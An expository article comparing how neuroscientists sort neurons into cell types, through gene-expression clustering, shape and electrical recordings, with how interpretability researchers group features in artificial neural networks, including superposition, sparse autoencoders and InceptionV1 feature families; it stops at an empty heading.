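# Neuronal cell types as a guide to grouping features in neural networks

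## Neurons, network features and why people sort them

A neuronal cell type is a group of nerve cells that resemble one another, and differ from other nerve cells, in several properties at once, such as their shape, their electrical behaviour and the genes they use. Biologists have sorted neurons into types for more than a century. More recently, researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained artificial neural networks work internally, have started to sort features, the properties of an input that a network represents. Their families of features look a good deal like neuroscientists' cell types. In both fields, the groups may reflect divisions that exist in the brain or the network, or they may reflect the convenience of the people who defined them.

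### Neurons and the parts list

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends signals on. Its branching fibres, the dendrites, collect the input. If enough arrives, the cell fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down a longer fibre, the axon, and triggers the release of a chemical onto the next cells at contact points called synapses. Excitatory neurons make the cells they contact more likely to fire, and inhibitory neurons make them less likely. In the cortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain, the two kinds also differ in shape and spiking. According to *Electrophysiological and Transcriptomic Features Reveal a Circular Taxonomy of Cortical Neurons*, excitatory cells usually have small spines on their dendrites and one long dendrite, whereas inhibitory cells mostly lack spines, are more compact and tend to spike faster. A cell's effect on its neighbours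 therefore gives some indication of how it looks.

Neuroscientists sort neurons into types mostly because there are so many neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has hundreds, a fruit fly about a hundred thousand, a mouse millions and a human billions, according to *Open Frontiers in Neural Cell Type Investigations*. Worm biologists have named every neuron and can find the same one in another worm. In mice, a laboratory can only hope to find another cell of the same type. *Multimodal cortical neuronal cell type classification* cites a recent suggestion that the mammalian brain has several thousand types, which is a daunting number but still small enough to work through.

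If one group finds that silencing certain inhibitory cells disturbs an animal's vision, a second group can check the finding only if it can identify the same cells. In *Classifying Neuronal Cell Types Based on Shared Electrophysiological Information*, Ophir, Shefi and Lindenbaum (2024) give this consistency between laboratories as a reason to classify neurons. In a 2022 review, Zeng adds that researchers have trouble relating one study to another without a reproducible way to label a type. The labels are usually genetic. An engineered animal or virus puts a marker, or a switch, only into cells that use a certain gene. Zeng credits such tools with the vast majority of what biologists know about cell types and their functions, though most of the tools still target broad groups or mixtures.

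Anatomists in the nineteenth century made the first classifications with the microscope, sorting the cells of the cortex into pyramidal, granular and spindle-shaped ones. Camillo Golgi then found a stain that blackens only a few cells in a slice of tissue, so each stained neuron can be seen with all its branches. Santiago Ramón y Cajal used this stain to show that neurons are separate cells of remarkably different shapes, which he called the "butterflies of the soul", as *The Neuron Phenotype Ontology* recounts. He drew this variety across species and brain regions, and he too tried to classify neurons by shape.

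According to *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience*, Golgi divided cortical cells into those with a long axon and few side branches and those with a short axon that splits into many, and he assigned the first to movement and the second to sensation. Cajal refuted this by finding many long-axon cells in the sensory organs and short-axon cells in every nerve centre. Both shapes exist, but Golgi was wrong to infer function from them. People who sort cells by one property today and expect each group to share another make the same kind of inference.

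Most sorting of neurons now starts from the genes they use. Nearly all of an animal's cells carry much the same DNA, but a neuron and a liver cell are very different because each uses a different selection of genes. To use a gene, a cell copies it into RNA, and for many genes it then builds a protein from the RNA. Biologists call this gene expression. The full set of RNA molecules in a cell is its transcriptome, and single-cell RNA sequencing counts those molecules for each gene in individual cells. This produces a list of thousands of numbers for each cell, and clustering algorithms group cells with similar lists.

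Such a list mixes genes tied to a cell's lasting identity with genes that reflect its current state, such as its metabolism, stress or adjustment to its surroundings. Yang, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *Identity crisis*, tested how much of a neuron's identity survives a drastic change of surroundings. They separated neurons from the cortex of newborn mice, grew them in a dish for two weeks and compared their gene expression with that of cells from intact mouse brains. They labelled the cells by combining votes from eight automatic methods. With 14-day-old mice as the reference, 80 per cent of the cultured neurons fell into groups with confident labels, and all the major kinds of neuron were present. Some cells matched no known kind. The cultured cells also varied more around the average for their kind, though poorer sequencing of the cultured samples may explain part of this.

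Neuroscientists have no standard definition of a cell type. Zeng calls it an open question to what extent groups based on gene expression are true types, and how finely to divide them. Yang and colleagues point out that researchers used gene expression to distinguish 19 excitatory types in the primary visual cortex in 2016 and 33 in 2018.

### Units, directions and superposition

An artificial neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer has many units, also called neurons, after the cells. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the unit's activation. During training, a program gradually adjusts the weights until the network does its task well, and nobody decides in advance what a particular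 unit should respond to. For one input, the activations of a layer of 512 units form a list of 512 numbers, which is a point, or an arrow from the origin, in a 512-dimensional space called the layer's activation space.

A researcher can find out what a unit responds to by trying many inputs, roughly as a physiologist does with a cell. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) did this with InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, and found units that respond to curves, car bodies and dog heads. They also found one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Units like this, which respond to several unrelated things, are called polysemantic. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a unit in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Polysemantic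 units make a network hard to explain. If a unit with five meanings feeds into another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections, which a researcher cannot consider separately.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own combination of units. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this by training small networks to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. The researchers then made the features sparse, meaning that each was zero on most inputs. When each feature was zero 80 per cent of the time, the network kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per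 cent it kept all five, and their directions formed a pentagon.

Suppose a network represents five features as arms of length 1 pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon, so that neighbouring arms are 72 degrees apart. When one feature is present at strength 1, a reading along the next arm gives cos 72°, about 0.31, instead of 0. Elhage and colleagues call such false readings interference. A negative offset before the final ReLU can set small ones to zero, and the arrangement works as long as the features are sparse enough that several seldom appear together. A space of *n* dimensions has only *n* directions at exact right angles, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*, so larger spaces have room for many more features. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones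 may need directions with less interference.

*Toy Models of Superposition* left open how much of this carries over to large networks. Olah and colleagues had already seen something like it in InceptionV1, though, where one layer contains a clean car detector and the next spreads the car signal over units that mostly detect dogs.

On this view a feature is a direction in activation space, which may or may not line up with a single unit, and an activation is a sum of such directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. The standard example comes from word vectors, the lists of numbers by which language models encode words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result near "queen". It is harder to settle what should count as a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered calling any function of the input a feature, but that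 would include mixtures such as cat-plus-car. Restricting the word to properties that people understand would exclude any that a network represents but people have not discovered. They worked with a third definition, a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated unit. They admitted that this was slightly circular and advised against committing to any definition early.

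If features sit in superposition, researchers need a way to get them out, and the common tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a small second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as sums of a few directions. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a language model with one layer of 512 units, using 8 billion recorded activations. Given an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$, the SAE first computes a longer list of feature strengths, $\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e)$, and then builds a copy, $\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_i f_i \mathbf{d}_i$. The vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$ and has length 1. Training adjusts these directions, the encoder weights $W_e$ and the offsets $\mathbf{b}_d$ and $\mathbf{b}_e$ to minimise, over the set $X$ of recorded activations,

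$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in X}\Big(\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{f}\rVert_1\Big)$$

The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second is the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by $\lambda$, which the researcher sets. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active on each input and makes the copy less accurate.

The researcher also sets the number of features. Bricken and colleagues tried sizes from 512 to 131,072 and studied one set of 4,096 closely. Some SAE features seem to match nothing in the network under study. In some runs, a group of features fired on about one token (a word or piece of a word) in ten million. Almost none of them made sense to a reader, and the researchers attributed them to the SAE's training. They took no position on whether a model is in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether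 features are a convenient description after the fact. But finding similar features in separately trained models suggested to them that features have some existence beyond a single model.

### Families of units in a vision model

Olah and colleagues had drawn the parallel with biology explicitly in 2020, setting three claims about networks beside three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Schwann took the cell as the unit of living things, and they proposed the feature as the fundamental unit of neural networks. They also claimed that features join into circuits and that similar features form in different networks. They described all three claims as speculative and noted that Schwann's third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. They called the project a "cellular biology of deep learning". They acknowledged that the case for it would weaken if networks shared no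 features, just as it would be doubtful whether to study cells in general if every species had cells with entirely different organelles.

Researchers used the word "family" for a set of features in one layer that detect small variations of the same thing. Their best case was the curve detectors of InceptionV1. Each responds to an arc with a radius of about 60 pixels at one orientation, and together they cover the full circle. When the researchers rotated a photograph that excited one of these units, its response faded as the unit for the next orientation took over. Images optimised by computer to excite the units showed curves. The weights feeding into the units formed the shape of a curve, units in later layers used the curve detectors to build circles and spirals, and a version with weights set by hand behaved much like the original. The researchers thank Brian Wandell for pressing them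 in 2019 on the importance of families of neurons, so neuroscience had some part in this approach.

The same six people then sorted all 1,056 units in the first five layers of InceptionV1 into families by hand. For each unit, they looked at optimised images, the photographs that excited it, how the previous layer built it and how the next layer used it. They wrote whole articles about a few units but spent only a few minutes on many others. The families range from simple edge and colour-contrast detectors in the first layer to detectors of fur and of the boundaries between objects in the fifth. Line detectors make up about a quarter of the third layer. Some units in the fifth layer didn't fit neatly into any family. They seemed to be on the way to detecting some part of an animal but also responded to many other things.

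The researchers described these families as ad hoc groupings meant mainly to help people find their way around. They suspected that some were "real", and regarded others as categories of convenience or had little confidence in them. They defended the exercise by citing Dmitri Mendeleev, who is said to have found the periodic table by shuffling cards with the elements written on them, and the naturalists who classified species before anyone had a theory of evolution. In neuroscience, *Neuron type classification in rat brain* also likens the classing of neurons to Mendeleev's work. The comparison is demanding, because Mendeleev's table went on to predict elements that no one had yet found. For InceptionV1, the nearest support was that curve detectors and a few other families also appeared in other vision networks, and Olah and colleagues called their evidence for that anecdotal. They ended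 by asking whether the families reflect fundamental clusters of features or a helpful but otherwise somewhat arbitrary taxonomy, and why features should form families at all.

Five years later, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) returned to the biological comparison in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from their employer, Anthropic. They built a more readable stand-in for the model with 30 million features and merged related features by hand into supernodes to make their diagrams legible. They proposed that features are to a model what cells are to an organism. In a note, they cautioned against taking this too literally, because cells are well defined, while the notion of a feature "remains fuzzy" and changes as the tools improve.

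Because a neuron has a membrane, two anatomists who disagree about its type will usually still agree that it is one cell. But two SAEs of different sizes, trained on the same activations, produce different lists of features, so an interpretability researcher can be unsure what the features are as well as how to group them. In both fields, though, people study a few members of a group and draw conclusions about the others. When does a group of cells or features reflect a natural kind, a division in the world that supports such conclusions, and when is it only a convenient way to sort them?

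## Sorting neurons by gene expression

Neuroscientists came to rely on gene expression after other properties had failed to produce a classification that every laboratory could use. In 2005 a group of them met in Petilla, Spain, and agreed on a common vocabulary for the shapes, electrical behaviour and molecules of the inhibitory neurons of the cortex, but they did not produce a working classification. *A community-based transcriptomics classification and nomenclature of neocortical cell types* (Yuste, Hawrylycz and colleagues, 2020) attributes this partly to small samples. Many early studies described dozens of neurons, or at most hundreds, while the human neocortex has nearly 20 billion.

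They proposed basing the classification on gene expression instead. Single-cell RNA sequencing can measure tens of thousands of cells or more in the same way, and the genes a cell uses underlie its shape and behaviour. Zeng adds that electrical behaviour is a poor basis for a complete catalogue because it varies with conditions and is hard to record in enough cells.

Researchers call a cluster of cells defined by gene expression alone a transcriptomic type, or t-type. Yuste and colleagues wanted a probabilistic definition, in which a t-type is a statistical cluster in the space of gene expression and membership does not depend on a short list of genes. Researchers find the clusters through a series of computations and choose the settings at nearly every step.

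### From cells to a table of numbers

In *Shared and distinct transcriptomic cell types across neocortical areas* (2018), Tasic, Yao and colleagues published the thresholds they used in their version of the procedure. They took cells from two distant areas of the mouse cortex, the primary visual cortex and the anterior lateral motor cortex, which helps to plan movements. They sliced the tissue, broke it up with an enzyme and sorted single cells into tubes. They copied each cell's RNA into DNA, made many copies of the DNA and sequenced short fragments of it, called reads. A computer then matched the reads to genes. The median cell had about 2.5 million reads and about 9,500 genes in use.

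The result is a count matrix, a table with a row for each gene, a column for each cell and the number of matching reads in each box. Tasic and colleagues removed cells with fewer than 100,000 reads or fewer than 1,000 detected genes. They also removed doublets, pairs of cells that ended up in one tube and looked like a single cell with the markers of both.

Cells differ in their total number of reads for reasons unrelated to cell type, such as how much RNA survived the procedure. Normalisation corrects for this by dividing each count by the cell's total and multiplying by a million. A gene with 50 reads in a cell with 2.5 million comes to 20 counts per million (CPM), and so does a gene with 100 reads in a cell with 5 million. The researchers then took the logarithm, $\log_2(\mathrm{CPM}+1)$, so that a few highly expressed genes would not outweigh the rest. On this scale, a rise from 10 to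 20 CPM adds 0.93 and a rise from 1,000 to 2,000 adds 1.00, so a doubling adds about the same amount whether a gene's expression is low or high.

Many genes vary between cells by little more than measurement noise, so the next step keeps only those that vary more than expected. The expected variation depends on how strongly cells express the gene, so Tasic and colleagues fitted a curve of dispersion (the variance divided by the mean) against average expression and ranked genes by how far they lay above it. They had already deleted some genes, including mitochondrial, ribosomal and sex-specific ones. These deletions limit what can become a type, since a difference between male and female cells that shows only in the deleted genes cannot produce a cluster.

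The remaining genes still give each cell hundreds or thousands of expression levels, many of them redundant because they rise and fall together. Principal component analysis finds the combinations of genes, called components, along which the cells differ most. Tasic and colleagues described each cell by at most 20 of these components. They dropped any component that correlated above 0.7 with known differences between batches of experiments or with the number of genes detected in the cell, which they took as a sign of sample quality. In parallel, they ran a second method, which summarises modules of genes that vary together and is better at finding rare clusters.

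### Groups in a graph

To find groups among these points, the program links each cell to the cells nearest to it. In the method that Tasic and colleagues used for more than 4,000 cells, a link has more weight when the two cells share more of their neighbours. A community detection algorithm then searches this network for groups with many links inside and few between. It scores a division into groups by its modularity:

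$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left[A_{ij} - \gamma\,\frac{k_i k_j}{2m}\right]\delta(c_i,c_j)$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the weight of the link between cells $i$ and $j$, or zero if they have none, $k_i$ is the total weight of the links at cell $i$, and $m$ is the total weight of all the links. The group of cell $i$ is $c_i$, and $\delta$ equals 1 when two cells are in the same group and 0 otherwise, so only pairs inside a group count. The term $k_i k_j/2m$ is the expected link weight between cells $i$ and $j$ if the links were placed at random. The resolution parameter $\gamma$ multiplies this expected weight. Raising $\gamma$ increases the penalty for grouping loosely linked cells, so the best division has more and smaller groups.

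Thousands of cells can be divided in too many ways to score them all, so the Louvain algorithm builds groups step by step. It starts with each cell in its own group and moves cells one at a time into a neighbouring group whenever that raises $Q$. It then treats each group as a single node and repeats the process. The Leiden algorithm, a later revision, adds a step that ensures the members of each group are connected by a chain of links.

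The formula does not require a gap between groups. Suppose six cells form a row, as they might along a smooth gradient, with a link of weight 1 between neighbors. There are five links, so $m = 5$. The two end cells have $k = 1$ and the other four have $k = 2$. Cutting the row in the middle keeps four of the five links, or 0.8, inside a group. Each half has a total $k$ of 5 out of 10, so the expected share is $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$, and $Q = 0.8 - 0.5\gamma$.

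| Division of the six cells | $Q$ | $\gamma = 1$ | $\gamma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group of six | $1 - \gamma$ | 0 | −1 |
| Two groups of three | $0.8 - 0.5\gamma$ | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| Three pairs | $0.6 - 0.34\gamma$ | 0.26 | −0.08 |

At $\gamma = 1$ the best division is two groups of three, and at $\gamma = 2$ it is three pairs. A single group scores best only when $\gamma$ is below 0.4, and above 5 each cell is its own group. All five links are equally strong, so the best division at $\gamma = 1$ cuts the link between the third and fourth cells only because it is in the middle of the row. A researcher who ran the search again would find the same two groups and might take this as a sign that they are real. If the two ends of the row are also linked to form a ring, five different divisions tie for the best score at $\gamma = 1$, and a second run could return any of them.

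Modularity can also merge groups that are clearly separate. Joining two groups with total link weights $K_a$ and $K_b$ raises $Q$ whenever the weight of the links between them exceeds $\gamma K_a K_b/2m$. Suppose a graph of 4,000 cells has 18,000 links of weight 1, and two sets of ten cells each have all 45 possible links inside and a single link between them. Each set's total is 91, because internal links count twice, so at $\gamma = 1$ the threshold is $91^2/36{,}000$, or about 0.23. The two sets merge because the link between them has a weight of 1, which exceeds the threshold.

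Tasic and colleagues cite this resolution limit as the reason the Louvain algorithm tends to miss small clusters. For 4,000 cells or fewer, they switched to Ward's method, which repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds least to the spread within groups. They also repeated the whole sequence inside each cluster, with newly chosen genes and components, until no cluster would split further.

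### Which clusters survive

A procedure that keeps splitting clusters needs a rule for stopping. Tasic and colleagues compared each cluster with its two nearest neighbours, one gene at a time. To count as different, a gene had to be expressed more than twice as strongly in one cluster as in the other, with a *P* value below 0.01 after correction for the number of genes tested. More than half of the cells in that cluster had to express it, and $(p_1 - p_2)/p_1$ had to exceed 0.7, where $p_1$ is the larger proportion of expressing cells and $p_2$ the smaller. For example, a gene expressed in 80 per cent of one cluster's cells and 20 per cent of the other's passes this last test with 0.75, but one expressed in 80 and 30 per cent fails with 0.63.

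Each gene that passed added $-\log_{10}$ of its corrected *P* value, up to 20, to the score for a pair of clusters. The program merged the two clusters unless their score exceeded 150, which takes at least eight genes. It also merged any cluster with fewer than four cells into another.

The number of types depends on the chosen threshold of 150. Tasic and colleagues also tried thresholds of 80 and 300 on 2,880 cells of the Sst subclass, a broad group of inhibitory neurons named after the gene for somatostatin, and got more types at 80 and fewer at 300. At 300, a type called Sst-Tac1-Tacr3 merged with its neighbour, which they gave as an example of how a stricter threshold can hide a cell state, a temporary condition of the cell. They had compared their cells with those of mice raised in the dark, some of which were then exposed to light, and found that several of their types had unusually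 high or low levels of the genes that respond to recent activity. They concluded that some of their types probably represent states. A looser threshold may therefore separate cells by real differences that have little to do with lasting identity.

To see how stable the clusters were, the researchers repeated the clustering 100 times, each time on a random 80 per cent of the cells, and recorded how often each pair of cells landed in the same cluster. They merged two clusters if the rate at which cells from different clusters landed together was within 0.25 of the rate for cells from the same cluster. For instance, they merged two clusters if cells from the same cluster landed together 95 per cent of the time and cells from different clusters did so 75 per cent of the time. Finally, they inspected the results and removed clusters that they judged to be artefacts, including two that contained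 only cells labelled by an injected tracer virus.

To arrange the clusters in a hierarchy, Tasic and colleagues took the median expression of 4,020 genes in each cluster and correlated the clusters with one another. They joined the most similar clusters first, then joined the resulting groups until they formed a single tree. This method produces a tree even from data with no hierarchy, so they used resampling to estimate how reliably each branch appeared and collapsed branches that scored 0.4 or less.

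A tree also gives each type only one place. L6b-Col8a1-Rprm, a type in the deepest layer of the visual cortex, shares markers with its own subclass and with a type in a subclass that sends axons to the thalamus, but the tree shows only the first relation. Tasic and colleagues showed the second in another kind of diagram, in which each type is a disc and lines join types that have intermediate cells between them.

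### Core cells, intermediate cells and the Allen taxonomies

The institute identified the intermediate cells with a check it had introduced in an earlier study. *Adult Mouse Cortical Cell Taxonomy Revealed by Single-Cell Transcriptomics* (Tasic, 2016) summarises that study, which sorted 1,679 cells from the primary visual cortex of adult male mice into 49 types. Of these, 23 were inhibitory, 19 excitatory and 7 non-neuronal. After clustering, the group trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to assign cells to the clusters. They called a cell core if the classifier consistently put it in the same cluster and intermediate if it did not. There were 1,424 core cells and 255 intermediate ones, about 15 per cent. Previous studies had either excluded such cells or given each a single identity.

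Only one intermediate cell lay between the inhibitory, excitatory and non-neuronal classes, while some neighbouring types shared many. Tasic interpreted many intermediate cells between two types as a sign of a continuum, and none as a sign that the types were discrete. She also acknowledged that the number of types depended on the measurement. The method detected an estimated 23 per cent of the RNA molecules in a cell. When the group kept only 100,000 reads per cell, out of a median of about 8.7 million, they found 35 types instead of 49. They found more subtypes when they lowered the minimum number of core cells in a type.

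The 2018 study sorted 23,822 cells from 352 mice into 133 types, of which 56 were excitatory, 61 inhibitory and 16 non-neuronal. By then the group had noticed that the random forest penalised small clusters, so they used a simpler classifier that assigns each cell to the cluster with the most similar median expression, or centroid. They divided the cells into five parts, computed the centroids from four and classified the fifth, repeating this for each part. After 100 rounds, they classed the 21,195 cells that had landed in the same cluster more than 90 times as core. The other 2,627, or 11 per cent, were intermediate, and 95 per cent of these were each assigned to only two clusters.

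Having 89 per cent core cells does not show that there are gaps between the types. Suppose 1,000 cells lie evenly spaced along a line and an algorithm splits them in the middle. The two centroids lie a quarter of the way in from either end. Recomputing them from a different 80 per cent of the cells moves the midpoint between them slightly, and only cells near it change sides, so almost all the cells are core. Many intermediate cells between two types are a good reason to suspect a continuum, as Tasic argued, but having few does not rule one out.

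Other results of the 2018 study are stronger evidence for the types. Nearly all the inhibitory types contained cells from both the visual and the motor area, whereas most excitatory types belonged to one area. The best-matched excitatory types of the two areas differed in a median of 78 genes, while inhibitory cells of the same type differed between the areas in a median of 2. The program worked from gene counts and had no information about which area a cell came from, so the contrast was not simply built in by the researchers.

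The finer divisions of the taxonomy were less stable. The 2016 study had found three types in layer 4 of the visual cortex, but the new criteria grouped them into a single type of 1,404 cells that could not be split. The researchers thought that sampling more cells and detecting genes better might have revealed cells with gene expression intermediate between the old types. The case became part of a wider dispute over whether cortical types are discrete.

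Five years later the institute covered the whole mouse brain. Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, sequenced around 7 million cells, kept about 4 million after quality control and found 5,322 clusters. They arranged these at four nested levels: classes, subclasses, supertypes and clusters. To build the levels they compared several sets of genes and found that the genes for transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on and off, separated the clusters best across the whole brain. According to Zeng, this is expected if each new cell type evolves by acquiring its own combination of transcription factors. Yao and colleagues then moved by hand a small fraction of the clusters to other classes, subclasses or supertypes.

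To find where the clusters lie, they imaged the RNA of 500 genes directly in 59 slices spanning one mouse's brain and matched each of about 4.3 million cells to the most similar cluster. Across the brain, cells of one type usually occupied particular places. This is not fully independent evidence for the clusters, because the researchers also considered location when they settled the final hierarchy. The upper (dorsal) parts of the brain had relatively few neuronal types, which differed sharply from one another, while the lower (ventral) parts had many closely related types.

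The count has risen since. In 2025 the Allen Institute released a consensus taxonomy that combines its own atlas with one from the Broad Institute. The Broad atlas grouped 4.4 million cell nuclei into 5,030 clusters.

| Level | Allen atlas, 2023 | Consensus, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cells and nuclei | about 4.0 million | 7,651,713 |
| Classes | 34 | 43 |
| Subclasses | 338 | 414 |
| Supertypes | 1,201 | 1,386 |
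| Clusters | 5,322 | 6,721 |

Combining two atlases with a little over 5,000 clusters each gave a joint atlas with more than 6,700, and even the number of classes rose. Some of the added clusters may be rare cells that one atlas had missed. Others may come from finer divisions that became possible with more cells. The totals alone are not enough to determine how many additions are of each kind.

Newer taxonomies from the institute cover mice of different ages. One includes about 1.2 million brain cells from mice aged 2 and 18 months. It has 847 clusters, and at least 14 of them, mostly glia (the brain's supporting cells), contain a disproportionate share of cells from one age. Another, dated January 2026, includes 568,654 cells from the visual cortex of mice between the embryonic stage and adulthood. It has 148 clusters divided into 714 subclusters, so "cluster" means the finest level in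 one Allen taxonomy and the second finest in another.

### Testing clusters on the data that made them

Tasic and colleagues' rule for keeping clusters apart relies partly on *P* values. A *P* value is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two groups were alike. The calculation assumes that the groups were fixed before anyone looked at the data. But a clustering algorithm groups cells with similar counts, so the groups will differ in their counts even when all the cells are of one kind.

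Suppose that the level of one gene follows a single bell curve across 100 cells, and that an algorithm cuts the cells at the median into a low half and a high half. The means of the two halves are about 1.6 standard deviations apart, while the standard deviation within each half is only about 0.6 of the original. An ordinary *t*-test then gives a *t* value of about 13 and a *P* value far below one in a trillion, although there are no types. With 1,000 cells, *t* rises to about 42, so collecting more data makes the false result look more significant. Statisticians call it double dipping to test groups on the same data that defined them.

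The other conditions in the 2018 rule reduce this problem. A twofold difference, or a large difference in the proportion of expressing cells, doesn't become easier to reach as the sample grows, and the cap of 20 points prevents a single gene from dominating the score. The score is therefore a reasonable measure of how well separated two clusters are, but it doesn't give the probability that a cluster is spurious. Repeating the clustering on random subsets doesn't give that probability either, because two random samples of 80 per cent share about 80 per cent of their cells, and the noise in a shared cell's counts is the same in both. The centroid check has a similar weakness, because the cells held out in each round had already helped to form the clusters and select the 4,020 genes.

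One remedy is to test how well the algorithm would split cells that all came from one population. Grabski, Street and Irizarry (2023), in *Significance analysis for clustering with single-cell RNA-sequencing data*, fit a statistical model of such a population to the cells under test, simulate new data from it, and cluster the simulated cells in the same way as the real ones. If the real cells don't separate clearly better than the simulated ones, the method merges the two clusters. It applies this test at each branch of a tree of clusters, starting from the top, and can also assess clusters from another algorithm. The researchers ran it on published atlases of the human lung and mouse cerebellum and found several cases in which the original analysis had divided cells too finely.

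Whether a clustering test finds one group of cells or two depends on the distribution it assumes for a single population. When a bell curve is split in the middle, the difference between the two halves accounts for 64 per cent of the variance. For cells spread evenly along a line, it accounts for 75 per cent. With enough cells, a test that assumes a bell curve can therefore split evenly spread cells into two groups even though there is no gap between them.

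*Inference after latent variable estimation for single-cell RNA sequencing data* (Neufeld, Gao and colleagues, 2022) proposed a different remedy, called count splitting. A program randomly assigns each RNA molecule the sequencer counted to table A or table B, with equal probability. A cell with 12 molecules of some gene might end up with 7 in A and 5 in B. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for random sampling of molecules, the random errors in A are independent of those in B. The researcher clusters the cells using A and tests for differences between the clusters using B. If the clusters in A arose by chance alone, the differences disappear in B.

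Dividing the cells instead of the counts would not work as well, because a researcher who clusters half of the cells must still assign the other half to clusters by their gene expression, and then tests the same gene expression for a difference. Counts often vary more than a Poisson distribution allows, in which case A and B remain correlated after count splitting and some of the inflation returns. Count splitting also suits counts of individual molecules better than counts of reads, such as those in the 2018 study, because one molecule can give rise to many reads.

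Count splitting removes clusters created by noise. If the six cells in a row were six thousand cells along a real gradient of gene expression, the cells at one end would differ from those at the other in both table A and table B, so the test would confirm the two groups found at $\gamma = 1$ and, just as readily, the three found at $\gamma = 2$.

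## Sorting neurons by shape, electrical behaviour, response and wiring

Sequencing measures many genes in each cell before anyone decides which ones matter. Other methods require more decisions at the start. An anatomist has to choose which features of a branching cell to measure, and a physiologist has to choose which currents or images to test it with. These choices can create or hide a group before any clustering begins.

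### Electrical behaviour and shape

The vocabulary that neuroscientists agreed on at Petilla relies on trained observers. To describe a cell's electrical behaviour, an observer injects a steady current and notes how the firing starts (evenly, after a delay or with a burst) and how it continues (for example, fast and regular, slowing down or irregular). The shared terms let laboratories compare descriptions, but two observers can still disagree about whether a cell bursts.

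In *Classification of electrophysiological and morphological types in mouse visual cortex* (2019), Gouwens, Sorensen and colleagues at the Allen Institute tried to replace such judgements with measurements. They kept slices of adult mouse cortex alive in a bath, attached a fine glass pipette to one neuron at a time, injected current through it and recorded the voltage. Every cell received the same set of stimuli, including 3-millisecond pulses, one-second steps and a slowly rising ramp. Drugs in the bath blocked signals from other neurons. After quality checks they had 1,938 cells, of which 928 had spiny dendrites and were presumably excitatory, and 1,010 had few or no spines and were presumably inhibitory.

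Two voltage traces are hard to compare point by point because one cell may fire twice during a step and another a hundred times. The researchers therefore divided the one-second response into 20-millisecond bins, averaged the properties of the spikes in each bin and filled the empty bins by interpolation. They built 13 sets of measurements in similar ways, including the shape of a spike, the voltage at which it starts and the path of the voltage between spikes. They then applied a variant of principal component analysis, in which each component combines only a few measurements, to reduce each excitatory cell to 54 numbers and each inhibitory cell to 56.

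They clustered these vectors with a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the data as several overlapping bell-shaped clouds and estimates the centre and width of each. One irregular group may need two or three clouds to cover it, so they then merged clouds that the model could not separate. They also merged clusters that did not reappear when they left out some of the cells. This gave 17 electrical types, or e-types. Clustering excitatory and inhibitory cells together instead of separately gave 14, including one that mixed the two classes.

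To record shape, the researchers also filled each cell with dye through the pipette, and they traced 461 stained cells in three dimensions. They clustered excitatory cells on 39 measurements of their dendrites and inhibitory cells on 45 measurements of both dendrites and axons, such as the number of branches, their total length and the depth of the cell body. This followed anatomists' custom of telling excitatory cells apart by the long apical dendrite and inhibitory cells by the axon. Because the excitatory measurements left out axons, two excitatory cells that send axons to different parts of the brain can count as one shape type, or m-type, if their dendrites look alike.

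| Measurements clustered | Cells | Excitatory types | Inhibitory types | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical (e-types) | 1,938 | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| Shape (m-types) | 461 | 19 | 19 | 38 |
| Both together (me-types) | 452 | 20 | 26 | 46 |

The 38 m-types average about 12 cells each, so a few unusual cells could affect the grouping. The researchers also ran their procedure for sorting neurons by shape on rat neurons that experts had sorted by eye. It split one of the experts' types in layer 2/3 into six and merged others, including two kinds of thick-tufted cell in layer 5. The rat data lacked some of the depth measurements used in the mouse, which may explain part of the disagreement.

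The last row of the table depends heavily on how the two modalities are combined. Labelling each of the 452 cells with both its e-type and its m-type gives 120 combinations, averaging fewer than four cells each. Clustering the two sets of measurements together gave 46 groups. A year earlier, Gouwens, Sorensen and colleagues (2018) had reported 112 combined types from 17 e-types and 35 m-types in a conference abstract, *Classification of morphological and electrophysiological types in mouse visual cortex*. Because that total is so close to 120, the later drop to 46 probably comes from the change of method and has little to do with the cells.

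Gouwens and colleagues acknowledged that cells within one of their e-types can differ a good deal, and that the algorithm has no obvious place to divide them if there are enough intermediate cells. Because they picked many cells from engineered mice to catch rare types, their data cannot give the proportion of each type in the cortex.

### Partial membership

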